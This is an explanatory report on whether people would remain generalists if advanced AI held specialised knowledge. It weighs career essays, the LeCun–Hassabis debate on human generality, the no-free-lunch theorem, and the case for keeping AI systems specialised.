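# Would people remain the generalists if advanced AI held the specialised knowledge?

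## What would it mean for people to keep general ability while machines hold the specialised knowledge?

On the human-generalist view, artificial intelligence (AI) would supply expert knowledge, and people would keep the lead in work that spans several fields. Writers on careers and management have taken up the idea as language models, the AI systems that learn from large bodies of text and answer in ordinary prose, have become good at specialist questions. On a rival view, machines will also match people at working across fields, which would leave people with narrow niches or with no work that anyone needs from them.

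Both views depend on what "general" means. Someone who calls people generalists may mean that they know a little about many things, that they learn new things fast, or that they can combine fields such as law and engineering in one plan. A machine could have any one of these abilities without the others, so the claim that people would remain the generalists may be true in one sense and false in another.

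### The terms

A domain is a field of knowledge or activity with its own facts, methods and usual problems, such as hydrology, tax law or chess. Convention determines how finely domains are divided (hydrology, for example, divides into rivers, groundwater and coasts). Specialised knowledge is what an expert in one domain knows and most people outside it do not.

In *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* (2016), the philosopher Neil Levy makes a related distinction between domain-specific and domain-general intelligence. In his account, domain-specific intelligence draws on a store of information about one problem and responds to a narrow range of inputs. It evolves when organisms face the same problem, such as spotting predators, for many generations. Domain-general intelligence can deal flexibly with whatever problems arise. Levy uses conversation as his test case. To pass for human, a machine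 has to keep up when the subject moves from Star Wars to Donald Trump, and relate each new subject to what came before.

Levy's "domain-general" covers abilities that can come apart. The wider term used here is cross-domain ability, meaning competence that spans fields, and it has three parts:

- **Breadth** is being competent at many different kinds of task. A doctor who plays the cello and keeps bees has breadth, even if she never uses one skill in the service of another.
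- **Transfer** is using what was learned on one kind of task to handle an unfamiliar one. A bridge engineer shows it when she faces her first leaking reservoir and works out the fault from what she knows about loads.
- **Integration** is combining knowledge from several fields in one judgement, plan or discovery.

People often confuse two notions of generality, according to *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a paper on what AI researchers should aim for. One of these notions concerns the wide range of tasks that an average educated person can do.

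Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* uses a stricter definition, in which AGI can perform any cognitive task at least as well as any human. Superintelligence is more capable still. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2014 as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest".

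The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological growth accelerates beyond human control, usually through self-improving AI. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, traces the basic argument to the statistician I. J. Good, who observed in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that far surpassed people at all such activities would therefore design better machines than people can, and those machines would design better ones again. Levy notes that "singularity" can name two events. The first is machines becoming much more intelligent than people, which he expects some time this century. The second is machines coming to control people's fate, much as people now control the fate of gorillas, and he thinks this may be much further off. So a person can expect the first event and still expect people to matter after it.

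"Super-specialist" could mean two nearly opposite things. It could describe a person who is competent only in a very narrow niche and depends on machines for everything else, or a person who specialises in joining fields together while machines supply the expert knowledge. The first has a precedent in what NDTV Profit's *AI Can Reduce Specialists' Roles* calls hyperspecialisation. Once transport and communication became cheap, companies split jobs into sub-tasks and sent them abroad, so that typists in Coimbatore, India, transcribed medical notes for patients in Ohio. From here on, this report uses "super-specialist" only for the person in the niche, and discusses the person who joins fields as part of the human-generalist view.

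### Four outcomes for one city

Suppose a city on a tidal river has to plan its flood defences. Hydrology helps estimate how high the water may rise and how often. Finance determines how much the city can borrow and for how long. The law determines which land the city can buy against the owner's will, and who can sue. Politics affects which districts will accept a wall, and whether anyone will accept living outside it. No single field is enough to choose a plan. A higher wall costs more, a cheaper route may cross land that the city cannot lawfully take in time, and a route that is both lawful and affordable may protect the rich districts while flooding the poor ones.

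People might combine the specialist advice that machines give them. A planner, for example, might ask machines for a flood model, a borrowing schedule and a legal opinion, and get all three within the hour. She could not have built the flood model and probably could not check its equations, but she and her colleagues would decide which trade-offs to make, and she would put the plan together. People who hold the human-generalist view expect this outcome.

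Machines might instead integrate the work while people fill niches. An AI system weighs the height of the wall against the interest on the debt, redraws the route when a legal obstacle appears, and gives people the tasks it cannot do. One inspector knows how a certain kind of old brick culvert fails, and another worker is good at talking with reluctant landowners in their kitchens. Both are super-specialists, and neither sees the whole plan. The AI system could itself be a program that passes work between a hydrology model, a finance model and a legal model. It could then have system-level generality, which is breadth that comes from combining specialised parts, even if no part is broad.

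If machines do both, the city gets its wall without anyone in the city contributing to the thinking, though the residents may still vote on it. Levy describes the fear that goes with this outcome, which is about people's significance rather than their extinction. Even machines that cared about human welfare might turn people into "pampered pets", unable to understand how the machines were acting for their good.

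The last possibility is that people and machines merge. If a link between brain and computer made the flood model part of the planner's own thinking, it would make little sense to ask which of them did the integrating. Levy credits the inventor Ray Kurzweil with the idea that human and machine intelligence will develop together. Levy also expects a partnership, but one that doesn't require people to transform their brains.

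To tell these outcomes apart, we can ask whether the plan would get worse if people were taken out of the planning. This is a better test than whether a mayor signs the plan, since a mayor may sign it in every case. If the plan would get worse because nobody had combined knowledge from the different fields, then people were the integrators. If it would be just as good, their part was ceremonial, or it rested on something other than ability, such as the right of residents to choose their own risks.

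### The view as its advocates put it

In *Why Generalists Own the Future*, Dan Shipper (2025), who runs the technology newsletter company Every, responds to his friend, the writer Nat Eliason. Eliason had called trying to be a generalist the worst professional mistake a person could make at present. He argued that everyone is getting access to basic competence in every white-collar skill, and that in three to five years anyone will be able to rent a generalist's whole set of skills for $30 a month.

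Shipper agrees that a language model will beat a person's shallow expertise. In the terms above, he concedes breadth and bases his case on transfer and integration. He argues that generalists solve problems that experts can't because they combine bits of knowledge from different fields, and that their real advantage is their ability and desire to adapt to new situations.

Shipper draws on *Range*, a book by David Epstein that separates "kind" environments from "wicked" ones. In a kind environment, feedback is immediate and clear patterns repeat, so experts do well by applying what worked before. In a wicked one, the rules are unclear or incomplete, patterns may not exist, and feedback is late, wrong or both. Flood defence is wicked, since a city may wait decades to learn whether its wall was high enough. Shipper places language models on the kind side. He compares them to having 10,000 PhDs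 on call, but finds them poor at entirely novel problems. He therefore thinks they threaten experts, whose strengths they share, while generalists can use them to get up to speed in a new field and handle the wicked problems themselves. He expects an "allocation economy", which pays people for how well they deploy intelligence rather than for what they know.

He also argues from history. In ancient Athens a citizen (an adult man, as Shipper notes) could be a judge, juror, senator and soldier at different times. Shipper agrees with the classicist H. D. F. Kitto that this broke down when the roles became too difficult for an ordinary man to learn. He argues that AI could make them easy enough again, and that this kind of versatile citizen might return even in a complex economy.

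Most of this depends on the claim that language models handle novel problems badly. Every first published the essay on 6 September 2024, and the models Shipper names are GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. The failures of two models from 2024 are weak evidence that machines will never handle such problems well. The editorial note on the March 2025 reissue described the piece as truer than ever but offered no test to show it. A second difficulty is that the machine Shipper describes, which stands in for 10,000 PhDs in most fields, is already broad. In 2016 Levy could still describe the most impressive AI systems as solvers of specific problems, but by the time of Shipper's essay, saying that the machine has the specialised knowledge meant that a single machine has nearly everyone's specialised knowledge.

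*AI Rewards Generalists Who Can Build New Skills* reaches a similar conclusion from what its author, Ng, sees in workplaces. The letter appeared in The Batch, the newsletter of the online-education company DeepLearning.AI. As AI writes more of the code, Ng says, developers spend more time choosing the technical architecture and helping to decide what the product should do, which used to be work for senior engineers. Demand for that work rises because it complements coding, which is becoming cheaper. Ng sees the same change in marketing, where people who might once have been copy editors or social media marketers now help to run whole campaigns. In recruiting, one person with AI does the work that some companies divide between a sourcer who finds candidates, a coordinator who handles the scheduling and a recruiter who runs the hiring.

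Ng describes the skill behind this general ability as managing "integration complexity", which means combining separate streams of work into a larger whole. In many jobs people get better at it as they become more senior. AI tends to take over the parts of a job whose results are easier to verify, which leaves people room for a broader role.

Ng's letter makes a narrower claim than its title might suggest, because he expects people to play broader roles *within* their disciplines. A marketer would take on more of marketing but would not move into an unrelated field. He allows that in some careers seniority still means going deeper, as with a doctor who concentrates on a single condition or a financial expert who audits cross-border deals. His evidence is his own observations, some of which he calls early signs. The broad role may be temporary even in his own field. Another piece in The Batch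 reports that generalist AI engineers create a lot of value "for now", and forecasts that the job will split into specialisms as it matures, as software engineering did.

Other advocates describe the human contribution slightly differently. Gilman (2026), in *How To Future-Proof Your Career In The Age Of AI*, expects the most prized workers to be those who can find what matters in a mass of machine output and turn it into action that other people understand and trust. A person might keep that trust even after machines surpass them in ability. Observer's *At Sun Valley, A.I. Isn’t the Only Competitive Advantage That Matters* (2026) agrees with Shipper that people are still better than machines at connecting disparate ideas, but attributes this mainly to people who have deep expertise and then broaden it.

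Shipper and Ng are both writing about work today, and neither essay mentions superintelligence. Shipper has in mind a worker with access to a chatbot, and Ng invites readers to compare their own jobs with what their teammates would have done in 2022. Applying their advice to a world of far more capable machines requires an assumption that neither author defends.

### A contradiction, and two ways out of it

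It is contradictory to claim that people will be the generalists alongside a superintelligence. By definition, a superintelligence greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains of interest. Fitting hydrology, finance, law and politics into one flood plan is such a domain, or at least a large part of several, so a superintelligence would greatly exceed people at it. But the human-generalist view is that people keep the lead at this kind of work.

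Integration can't be one of the exceptions that the word "virtually" allows in Bostrom's definition. Governing a city, running a hospital and designing a drug all call for knowledge from several fields at once, so a machine that integrated badly would fall short of people in many domains, and the definition would exclude it. On Vinding's definition, the human lead ends earlier, with AGI, because AGI does every cognitive task at least as well as any human. Integration could be an exception only under a looser definition of AGI, as a machine that matches people on most cognitive tasks.

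The view could be defended as a claim about which AI gets built. Perhaps developers will only ever produce machines that know each field deeply but combine fields poorly, in which case superintelligence in Bostrom's sense does not arrive. Anyone who forecasts this needs a reason why integration should stay hard for machines when expertise did not, and anyone who recommends it needs a way to hold back a developer who could do better. *AI Must Embrace Specialization* calls for specialised systems, but it values them for their adaptability and hopes for "zero-shot task transfer", which means carrying an ability over to a task with no practice on it. A machine like that might have little breadth, but it would have plenty of transfer, which Shipper reserves for people.

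People could also remain the generalists through comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less other output to do it, even if the other party is better at everything. People could therefore go on integrating even if machines did it better, but this replaces the claim that people keep the lead in ability with a claim about who does which job.

### Four premises

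Set out in full, the human-generalist view needs four things to be true:

1. People are general.
2. Machines will not match them across domains.
3. People can stay general without specialised knowledge of their own.
4. General ability would secure people a role.

Each of the four premises can fail while the others hold. Some researchers dispute even the premise that people are general, which looks like the safest of the four. *AI Must Embrace Specialization* has a section headed "Human Intelligence is Specialized". The contradiction above applies to the premise about machines. A defender who argues from comparative advantage instead can drop that premise, but must then rely much more on the last one.

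Shipper's rounded citizen depends on the premise about knowledge, because he can sit as a judge without having studied law. Observer's experts count against it, because they need depth before breadth does them much good. Three expeditions that Levy describes bear on this question, although he uses them to show that human success owes more to accumulated culture than to raw intelligence. In 1846 two well-prepared British ships got stuck in the ice at King William Island, in the Arctic, and every member of the expedition died. Roald Amundsen spent two winters there about half a century later and survived, because the Netsilik Inuit taught him many of the skills he needed. His survival favours the human-generalist view in that a capable person can borrow knowledge he could never have worked out alone, but Amundsen did have to learn the skills himself. The members of the Burke and Wills expedition,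 who tried to cross Australia in 1861, ate cakes that local Aboriginal people had made from the seeds of the nardoo plant, then made their own. They ground the seeds as they had seen it done but did not roast them first. The cakes satisfied their hunger but depleted their vitamin B, and probably hastened their deaths. A planner who takes a flood model from a machine, and knows no hydrology, is badly placed to notice a similar missing step.

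The last premise links having general ability to having a role that uses it. A planner might keep all her skill at combining knowledge from different fields and still find that nobody wants to use it. Ng is hopeful about demand for such skill and believes that broader roles will bring higher pay. Levy argues that even machines more intelligent than people would have reason to value human flourishing for what people add to discussions, because groups deliberate better when their members are sufficiently diverse. His argument requires people to think differently from machines, but not better.

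## Are human minds general in the first place?

In December 2025, two prominent AI researchers disagreed publicly over whether human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. He said people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised: "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reported.

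Hassabis calls the brain an approximate Turing machine, with an architecture that could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any step-by-step procedure. He says the same of AI foundation models, the large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses. He does not claim that people have universal intelligence, which would be the ability to act intelligently in every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. He accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from.

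LeCun said that people are terrible at chess because playing well means exploring a huge tree of moves and replies, and people cannot hold enough of it in memory. Hassabis found it amazing that people had invented chess, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Both could be right, since LeCun was judging how well people do one task and Hassabis how far they have moved from the tasks their ancestors faced.

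### The case that people are specialised

LeCun made the case at greater length in February 2026 with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They consider the ideas that people are general because an educated person can do a wide range of things, or because people can train for any task, such as medicine, plumbing or chess. They find both ideas circular, because people define generality by what people can do and then conclude that people are general.

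Their own explanation is that natural selection fitted people for survival in the physical world, so people find the skills needed for it easy, however complicated they are. They use this to explain Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking, are hard for computers, while chess, which is hard for people, turned out to be much easier to automate. A fully general mind ought to find tasks hard in proportion to the computation they take, but for people, difficulty seems to depend more on whether a task mattered to their ancestors.

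The chess player Magnus Carlsen is their main example. He has taken human adaptation to chess about as far as it goes, yet writing a program that plays much better than he does is no longer particularly difficult. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. They add that many animals do things people cannot do well, such as finding their way by echoes.

The chess example is about level of skill, though, not breadth. Shipper could accept everything LeCun says about Carlsen and still hold the human-generalist view, since it already leaves specialist excellence to machines. To challenge that view, LeCun needs an argument about how broad human abilities are.

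He gave one in an earlier interview, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If each fibre is either on or off, the eye can send 2^1,000,000 different patterns, a number with more than 300,000 digits. Each way of sorting those patterns into yes and no is a different function that someone might want to train the visual system to compute, and there are 2 to the power of 2^1,000,000 such functions. The brain can compute only a tiny fraction of them. Goldfeder and colleagues use the same point against Hassabis and against Elon Musk, who had sided with Hassabis. They argue that even if the brain is approximately a Turing machine, which they doubt, it has finite memory, time and attention, and that people feel general only because they can't perceive their blind spots.

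The count is correct, but it applies to every physical object that computes. Most of these functions have no description shorter than a complete list of their answers. That list would be 2^1,000,000 bits long, which is more than any brain or computer could store. If people are specialised because they can compute only a tiny fraction of the possible functions, then so is every machine that anyone will ever build, and we can't use the count to judge whether people or machines are broader.

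LeCun's other example in the interview is more telling. A baby's optic nerve is cut and fitted with a device that shuffles its million fibres, always in the same way. LeCun is certain that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the visual cortex mostly connects points that lie close together in the image and the shuffle would scatter them. The shuffle is fixed and could be described in about two megabytes, so no order is lost, and a more flexible learner could work out the shuffle from experience. If LeCun is right about the child, human vision depends on an assumption about the world that people cannot unlearn. Nobody has run the experiment, and his certainty rests on his understanding of how the cortex is wired.

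Goldfeder and colleagues grant that people can do, or quickly learn, a wide range of incredible things. They object mainly to calling this ability general, so the disagreement is partly about a word. But they also say that people adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved to address, which is hard to reconcile with tax law or hydrology, since no ancestor practised either. One could reply that tax law draws on older abilities, such as language and keeping track of who owes what to whom. But then the range of tasks "we evolved to address" includes nearly everything people have ever learned, and the claim that people are confined to it becomes much weaker.

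In place of AGI, they propose that researchers aim for superhuman adaptable intelligence, which could learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast a system picks up new skills. They expect specialised machines to achieve this, but the tasks people can do include integrating a flood plan, so a machine that met the definition could learn to do that better too.

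### The no-free-lunch theorem

Both sides of the argument mention the no-free-lunch theorem, a result from the 1990s. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives the relevant version, in which every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all possible yes/no problems. This seems to prove that no mind can be general.

Suppose, for example, that the city on the tidal river wants to predict floods from two facts, whether the tide is high or low and whether the rain is heavy or light. A rule labels each of the four possible situations "flood" or "dry", so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible rules. The city has records only for light rain, when it flooded at high tide and stayed dry at low tide. Four of the 16 rules fit these records, and they differ only in how they label the two situations with heavy rain.

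The table shows the share of the two unseen situations that each of three learners gets right. The first uses only the tide, so it predicts a flood at high tide and none at low tide. The second assumes that heavy rain reverses whatever light rain does, so it predicts the opposite. The third predicts a flood whenever the rain is heavy.

| What heavy rain really does (high tide, low tide) | "Only the tide matters" | "Heavy rain reverses it" | "Heavy rain always floods" |
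|---|---|---|---|
| dry, dry | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| flood, dry | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| dry, flood | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| flood, flood | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| **Average over all four rules** | **50%** | **50%** | **50%** |
| **Average if extra rain never prevents a flood** | **75%** | **25%** | **75%** |

Each learner averages 50% over the four rules, as would any other learner. If the records had been different, four other rules would have fitted them, with the same result, so the average over all 16 rules is also 50%. The average falls as the number of possible labels grows. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the general formula, which implies that a learner choosing among ten labels gets nine out of ten unseen cases wrong on average.

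The last row of the table drops the assumption that all the rules are equally likely. It includes only the two rules in which extra rain never prevents a flood that would otherwise have happened. The absurd learner falls to 25% and the other two learners rise to 75%. Those two do better, without being told anything about this particular river, because their guesses fit how water behaves.

Goldblum and colleagues make the same point about data in general. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of data. A repeating pattern has a short program, while a random string has none much shorter than itself. Nearly all possible strings are random in this sense, and the chance of drawing one that a program could shorten by 20 bits or more is at most about one in 500,000. A theorem that averages over all possible problems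 therefore averages almost entirely over noise. Goldblum and colleagues prove that when labels are random, a model's gain over guessing is limited by the length of its description divided by the number of examples, so the gain shrinks towards zero as the data grow.

Goldblum and colleagues could compress the labels of most of the real datasets they tried. They also took tables of data on subjects such as clicks and airline delays, rearranged them as images, and gave them to neural networks designed for computer vision. The tables have no spatial structure, but the networks still learned from them well enough for the researchers to prove limits on their error. A bias towards simple patterns, built for photographs, was therefore useful for airline delays too. People collected these datasets, presumably because they expected to find something in them, so the experiments are good evidence that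 the problems people care about share structure, but weaker evidence about the universe at large. LeCun says in AI Podcast that the molecules of a hot gas may move in some strongly ordered way that people are not wired to perceive.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that one can prove learning from experience works, given some bias towards structured environments and a preference for the simplest theory that fits the facts. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that no such bias is useful, which makes general learning look futile, contrary to what everyone experiences.

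The theorem also applies equally to people and machines. Anything that takes in labelled examples and returns a rule for labelling the rest counts as a learner, and that describes a planner's brain as well as a computer. If the theorem proved that machines must be specialists, it would prove the same of people, and nobody could be the generalist. Machines can also use any structure in the world that lets people avoid this limit. Goldfeder and colleagues rightly use the theorem to reject definitions of AGI that cover literally anything computable, but Hassabis was not defending such a definition.

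### Many dimensions

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, also questions human generality, but without the mathematics. In an April 2017 essay, he argued that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. If intelligence were a single quantity, he says, we should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, an octopus and a gorilla, and nobody can. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but is less intelligent in other ways. Human intelligence, in his view, is also a mix of abilities, shaped by what the species needed to survive, and it sits "in the corner somewhere" of the space of all possible minds. Kelly grants that someone could build a mind like a Swiss army knife, which does many things passably and none very well. But he thinks no single mind could do everything as well as specialised ones, because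 no design can maximise every dimension at once. He points out that after 200 years of industry, machines as a class beat people at every physical feat, yet no single machine beats an average person at all of them.

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, accepts that intelligence may have many dimensions but argues that minds can still be meaningfully compared. Playing centre field in baseball takes running, throwing, judging pitches and hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is better at it than the post's author because each is better at all of these skills. One mind could be more intelligent than another in the same way. On this account, machines would gradually overtake people in more and more dimensions, and for a long time each would be ahead in some.

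A reader objected in a comment on the post that we know the component skills of a centre fielder but have no such list for intelligence. That is a fair complaint about measurement, but it also applies to Kelly's side, because without a list nobody can say that people will stay ahead on at least one of the skills.

Kelly's point about trade-offs is sound when resources are equal, since a specialised design should then usually beat a general one at its own task. But the human-generalist view compares people with machines, and a machine need not have the same resources as a brain. The major-league player has also made trade-offs. He could perhaps run faster with less strength, and a sprinter would beat him over a hundred metres, but he is still better than an amateur at everything the position requires. A machine could likewise be worse than the best specialised machine in every field and still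 be better than people in all of them. Kelly's industrial example also leaves open the possibility that a system as a whole could be general.

### Octopuses and coins

In 2017 François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, published an essay arguing that an intelligence explosion, in which machines rapidly improve themselves far beyond human level, is impossible. One of his reasons was that intelligence is situational, tied to a particular body, environment and culture, and always specialised in some problem. In his view, human intelligence is specialised for being human, just as an octopus's is for being an octopus. He suggested that a newborn human brain placed in an octopus's body on the sea floor might not survive more than a few days. He also mentioned feral children, who grow up outside human culture and, by his account, never acquire language, and he cited the no-free-lunch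 theorem as showing that "general" intelligence does not exist.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) answered him in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He grants that people aren't absolutely general, since they would fail, like everything else, in a universe where the future had no connection to the past. But people have walked on the Moon, and octopuses haven't. The Moon has no air and humans didn't evolve for it, but learning from experience works there as it does on Earth. He concludes that the human brain solves a much broader problem than the octopus brain does.

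He illustrates degrees of generality with methods for predicting a coin. The narrowest always gives heads a probability of 0.73, which is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and useless for most others. Laplace's rule of succession learns the bias from the flips. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) on the next flip, so after four heads and no tails, the probability of tails is still one in six. Within a few hundred flips it does about as well as the fixed rule on the 0.73 coin, and it can also handle a coin that comes up heads 7% of the time. But if the sequence runs heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, the rule's estimate for heads only approaches one-third, while a person soon notices the pattern and predicts each flip. Solomonoff induction, the most general method, is an idealised one that favours short computer programs that fit the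 data so far. It could learn any pattern that a compact program generates, but it would need more computing power than any physical machine has.

People fall between Laplace's rule and Solomonoff induction in generality. That is compatible with everything Chollet says about human limits, and it leaves room for something more general than people. Yudkowsky treats the case of a human brain in an octopus's body as an open question about the part of the brain that controls movement. That part may be like the fixed rule and never able to learn eight arms, or it may be more like Laplace's rule with a head start, biased towards two arms but able to adapt. In either case, he expects that people at a console could learn to steer an octopus-shaped robot, as they learned to fly aeroplanes, because deliberate learning can make up for what instinct lacks. A similar reply could be made to LeCun's example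 of the scrambled optic nerve, since the child might see badly and still design a device that unscrambles the signal.

On feral children, Yudkowsky replies that human brains did not evolve to cope with a childhood without other people, since almost none occurred. Feral children show that human brains rely on culture to develop, but not how much culture a differently designed mind would need. His evidence about machines is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the game of Go by playing against itself for three days and surpassed everything people had learned about it. Go is a single game with fixed rules, so the program is better evidence that machines can exceed human ability than that they can master a broad range of tasks. Yudkowsky says he sees no sharp line between learning Go and learning to reason, but he does not show that there isn't one.

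The reply draws on an older definition. In *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, a post of October 2008, Yudkowsky proposed that intelligence is the power to steer events towards a goal, divided by the resources used. The "cross-domain" part separates people from bees and beavers. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but a person who watches both can learn to do either, or combine the two. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, could only play chess. If a mind is general to the extent that it can achieve goals in unfamiliar domains with a reasonable amount of resources, then people are more general than any other animal, and a machine could be more general than people. This is close to what the report calls transfer, with efficiency added.

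Chollet soon put less weight on the theorem. In his 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he noted that "every possible problem" in the theorem means a uniform distribution over all problems, which does not match the tasks of our universe. He still held that people are general only in a limited sense, but he now described general intelligence as a spectrum, which is fairly close to Yudkowsky's scale.

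### Tasks that no person can learn

Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, quotes Chollet's paper at length and goes further. By his definition, an agent is general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn, so people aren't general if a machine can learn even one task that they can't. His examples include estimating what someone's face looks like from a recording of their speech, recovering passwords from the sound of typing, and telling from a photograph of the retina whether someone smokes. Narrow AI systems could already do these things in 2020, and Yampolskiy thinks that no unaided person could learn to do them efficiently. He concludes that human-level AI and AGI are different goals. An AI that faithfully matched human abilities might be unable to multiply 317 by 913, since most people can't do that in their heads.

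Chollet's examples of human failure, which Yampolskiy repeats, are useful because they are so close to tasks people do well. People are fairly good at looking at a set of points and finding a short route through all of them. When researchers asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than one of the simplest methods, going to the farthest remaining point each time. People can understand this task, but most would not know they have this weakness.

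Yampolskiy's definition is so strict that no existing machine meets it either. He is wrong to argue that a machine could escape the no-free-lunch theorem by holding many algorithms and choosing among them. A program that chose among the three flood learners in the table would still have to make one prediction for each situation, and would still average 50% over the four rules. A collection of algorithms can, however, cover more of the structured problems that the world contains, which is enough for his broader point. He says that a person learns only a few fields and cannot simply copy what another person knows, whereas developers can put many abilities into one AI agent. He thought that the abilities of machines in 2020, if combined in one agent, would on average beat any single person across all problems, though perhaps not humanity as a whole.

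This last comparison is an estimate that Yampolskiy himself calls somewhat controversial, and it depends on which problems one counts. Most conceivable problems interest no one, so a fair comparison for the view that humans are generalists would use problems like the flood plan.

### From "general" to "broader than machines"

If LeCun and Yampolskiy are right that people are specialised, the first premise of the human-generalist view is false as stated. An advocate can reasonably answer that the specialised human range includes running cities and hospitals, and that nobody needs people to sort random patterns of nerve signals. But the advocate then has to show, without appealing to human generality, that machines will do badly inside that range.

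Human minds are general in Hassabis's sense because they could learn anything computable, given unlimited time and memory. But he calls both the brain and foundation models approximate Turing machines, so people would share this ability with their machines. It therefore can't explain why people would remain the better generalists.

Both accounts are compatible with a more modest premise, that people are broader than machines. LeCun could accept it because one specialised mind may still cover more ground than another. Hassabis could accept it because two systems that could learn everything in principle may learn at very different speeds in practice. This premise is also the one that matters for the human-generalist view. No theorem or thought experiment can establish it, so it requires testing people and machines on the same unfamiliar tasks.

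The comparison can depend on who is being compared. One person without tools knows a handful of fields, while humanity with its libraries and computers knows nearly all of them, and the same goes for one program and a network of programs. The result may also change soon. Hassabis believes AGI is possible within five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*. His colleague Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's work on Gemini, says reasoning keeps getting more general but the ability to learn from experience is still missing. If he is right, people are still ahead in one of the abilities a generalist needs most.

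## Is there good reason to expect machines to stay specialists?

People may be broader than machines today, but the claim that people will remain the generalists is a forecast, so it needs a reason to think that machines won't catch up. Most of the reasons given start from the advantages of specialisation.

### Concentrated effort

A system with limited resources usually does a task better if it spends all of them on that task. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder and colleagues find this pattern in biology, where an organism that can live in many environments has traits suited to each but never the best combination for any one. They expect markets to favour specialised AI in the same way, since users will neglect models that cost too much or make too many mistakes in the field that matters to them. They also describe a limiting case in which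 a designer spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, so that the share for each task shrinks towards zero.

Machine learning adds a problem called negative transfer. Training a neural network adjusts its parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, to reduce its errors. If the network trains on two tasks at once, one task may push a parameter up while the other pushes it down, and the compromise can leave the network worse at the tasks than two separate networks would be. Goldfeder and colleagues contrast this with AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its designers chose its architecture and training for that single purpose, and it set a new standard of accuracy. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry would be as good at predicting protein shapes.

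The limiting case settles little about the human-generalist view, which concerns only the finite number of fields that people work in. Training on several tasks can also improve performance on each of them, as Goldfeder and colleagues accept for tasks that share some structure. Stein's paradox, a result in statistics, shows that pooling can help even when the tasks have nothing in common. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, discuss it as an argument against their own position.

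Suppose the city on the tidal river measures ten unrelated quantities once each, such as the height of a wall, the interest on a bond and the weight of a lorry. The errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and the city chooses its units so that each error has a variance of one. If it uses each measurement as its estimate, the squared errors add up to ten on average. It can lower that expected total by multiplying all ten measurements by the same factor, 1 − 8/S, where S is the sum of their squares. The 8 is the number of quantities minus two, and the method needs at least three quantities. If the true values are all zero, the expected total falls from ten to two. The gain shrinks as the true values move away from zero, but it never disappears.

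This guarantee covers only the total error. Pooling can make the estimate of one particular quantity worse, so someone who cares only about the wall may still prefer a specialist. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that the general method may need far more computation, and that malicious users can more easily poison data pooled from many sources. Stein's paradox therefore shows that learning many things at once need not reduce overall accuracy, but not that broad systems will outperform specialists.

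Goldfeder and colleagues allow an exception to their rule, which is that a broad system might match the specialist if it specialises internally. Some large models already do this by routing. A small component examines each piece of the input and sends it to one or a few of the model's many sub-networks, so different inputs use different parameters and interfere less with one another. A system can also call a separate program, just as a biologist can run AlphaFold without being able to work out a protein's shape herself. Either way, the system as a whole is general. Yudkowsky similarly remarks, in a reply to Chollet published by MIRI, that it matters little whether we imagine a machine as a hundred agents or as one if its behaviour is coherent.

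Goldfeder and colleagues recommend building the strongest possible specialists and, where necessary, combining them into systems with carefully engineered coordination. AlphaFold is good evidence that a specialist can beat a generalist at one task. But a flood plan needs someone or something to combine the hydrology with the law, and a system like the one Goldfeder and colleagues propose might do that.

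### Specialisation as a safety measure

El-Mhamdi and colleagues want developers to keep machines specialised mainly because they think specialised machines are safer and easier to understand. They call a system general if outside users can ask it to perform many tasks, however complicated it is inside. Such systems tend to need very large models and varied data, some of it from dubious parts of the web. Both make it harder to protect private information or detect sabotage. Engineers can test a specialised module separately and give it only the access it needs. For example, SHA-256, a function that computes a short fingerprint of a file, does so little that researchers have studied it thoroughly for decades, and nearly all complex software now relies on it.

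They also point out that narrow, repetitive work bores people and can damage their health, while specialisation doesn't seem to harm algorithms in these ways. This gives the human-generalist view some support as a recommendation, since a society might reasonably give the narrow work to machines to spare people these harms.

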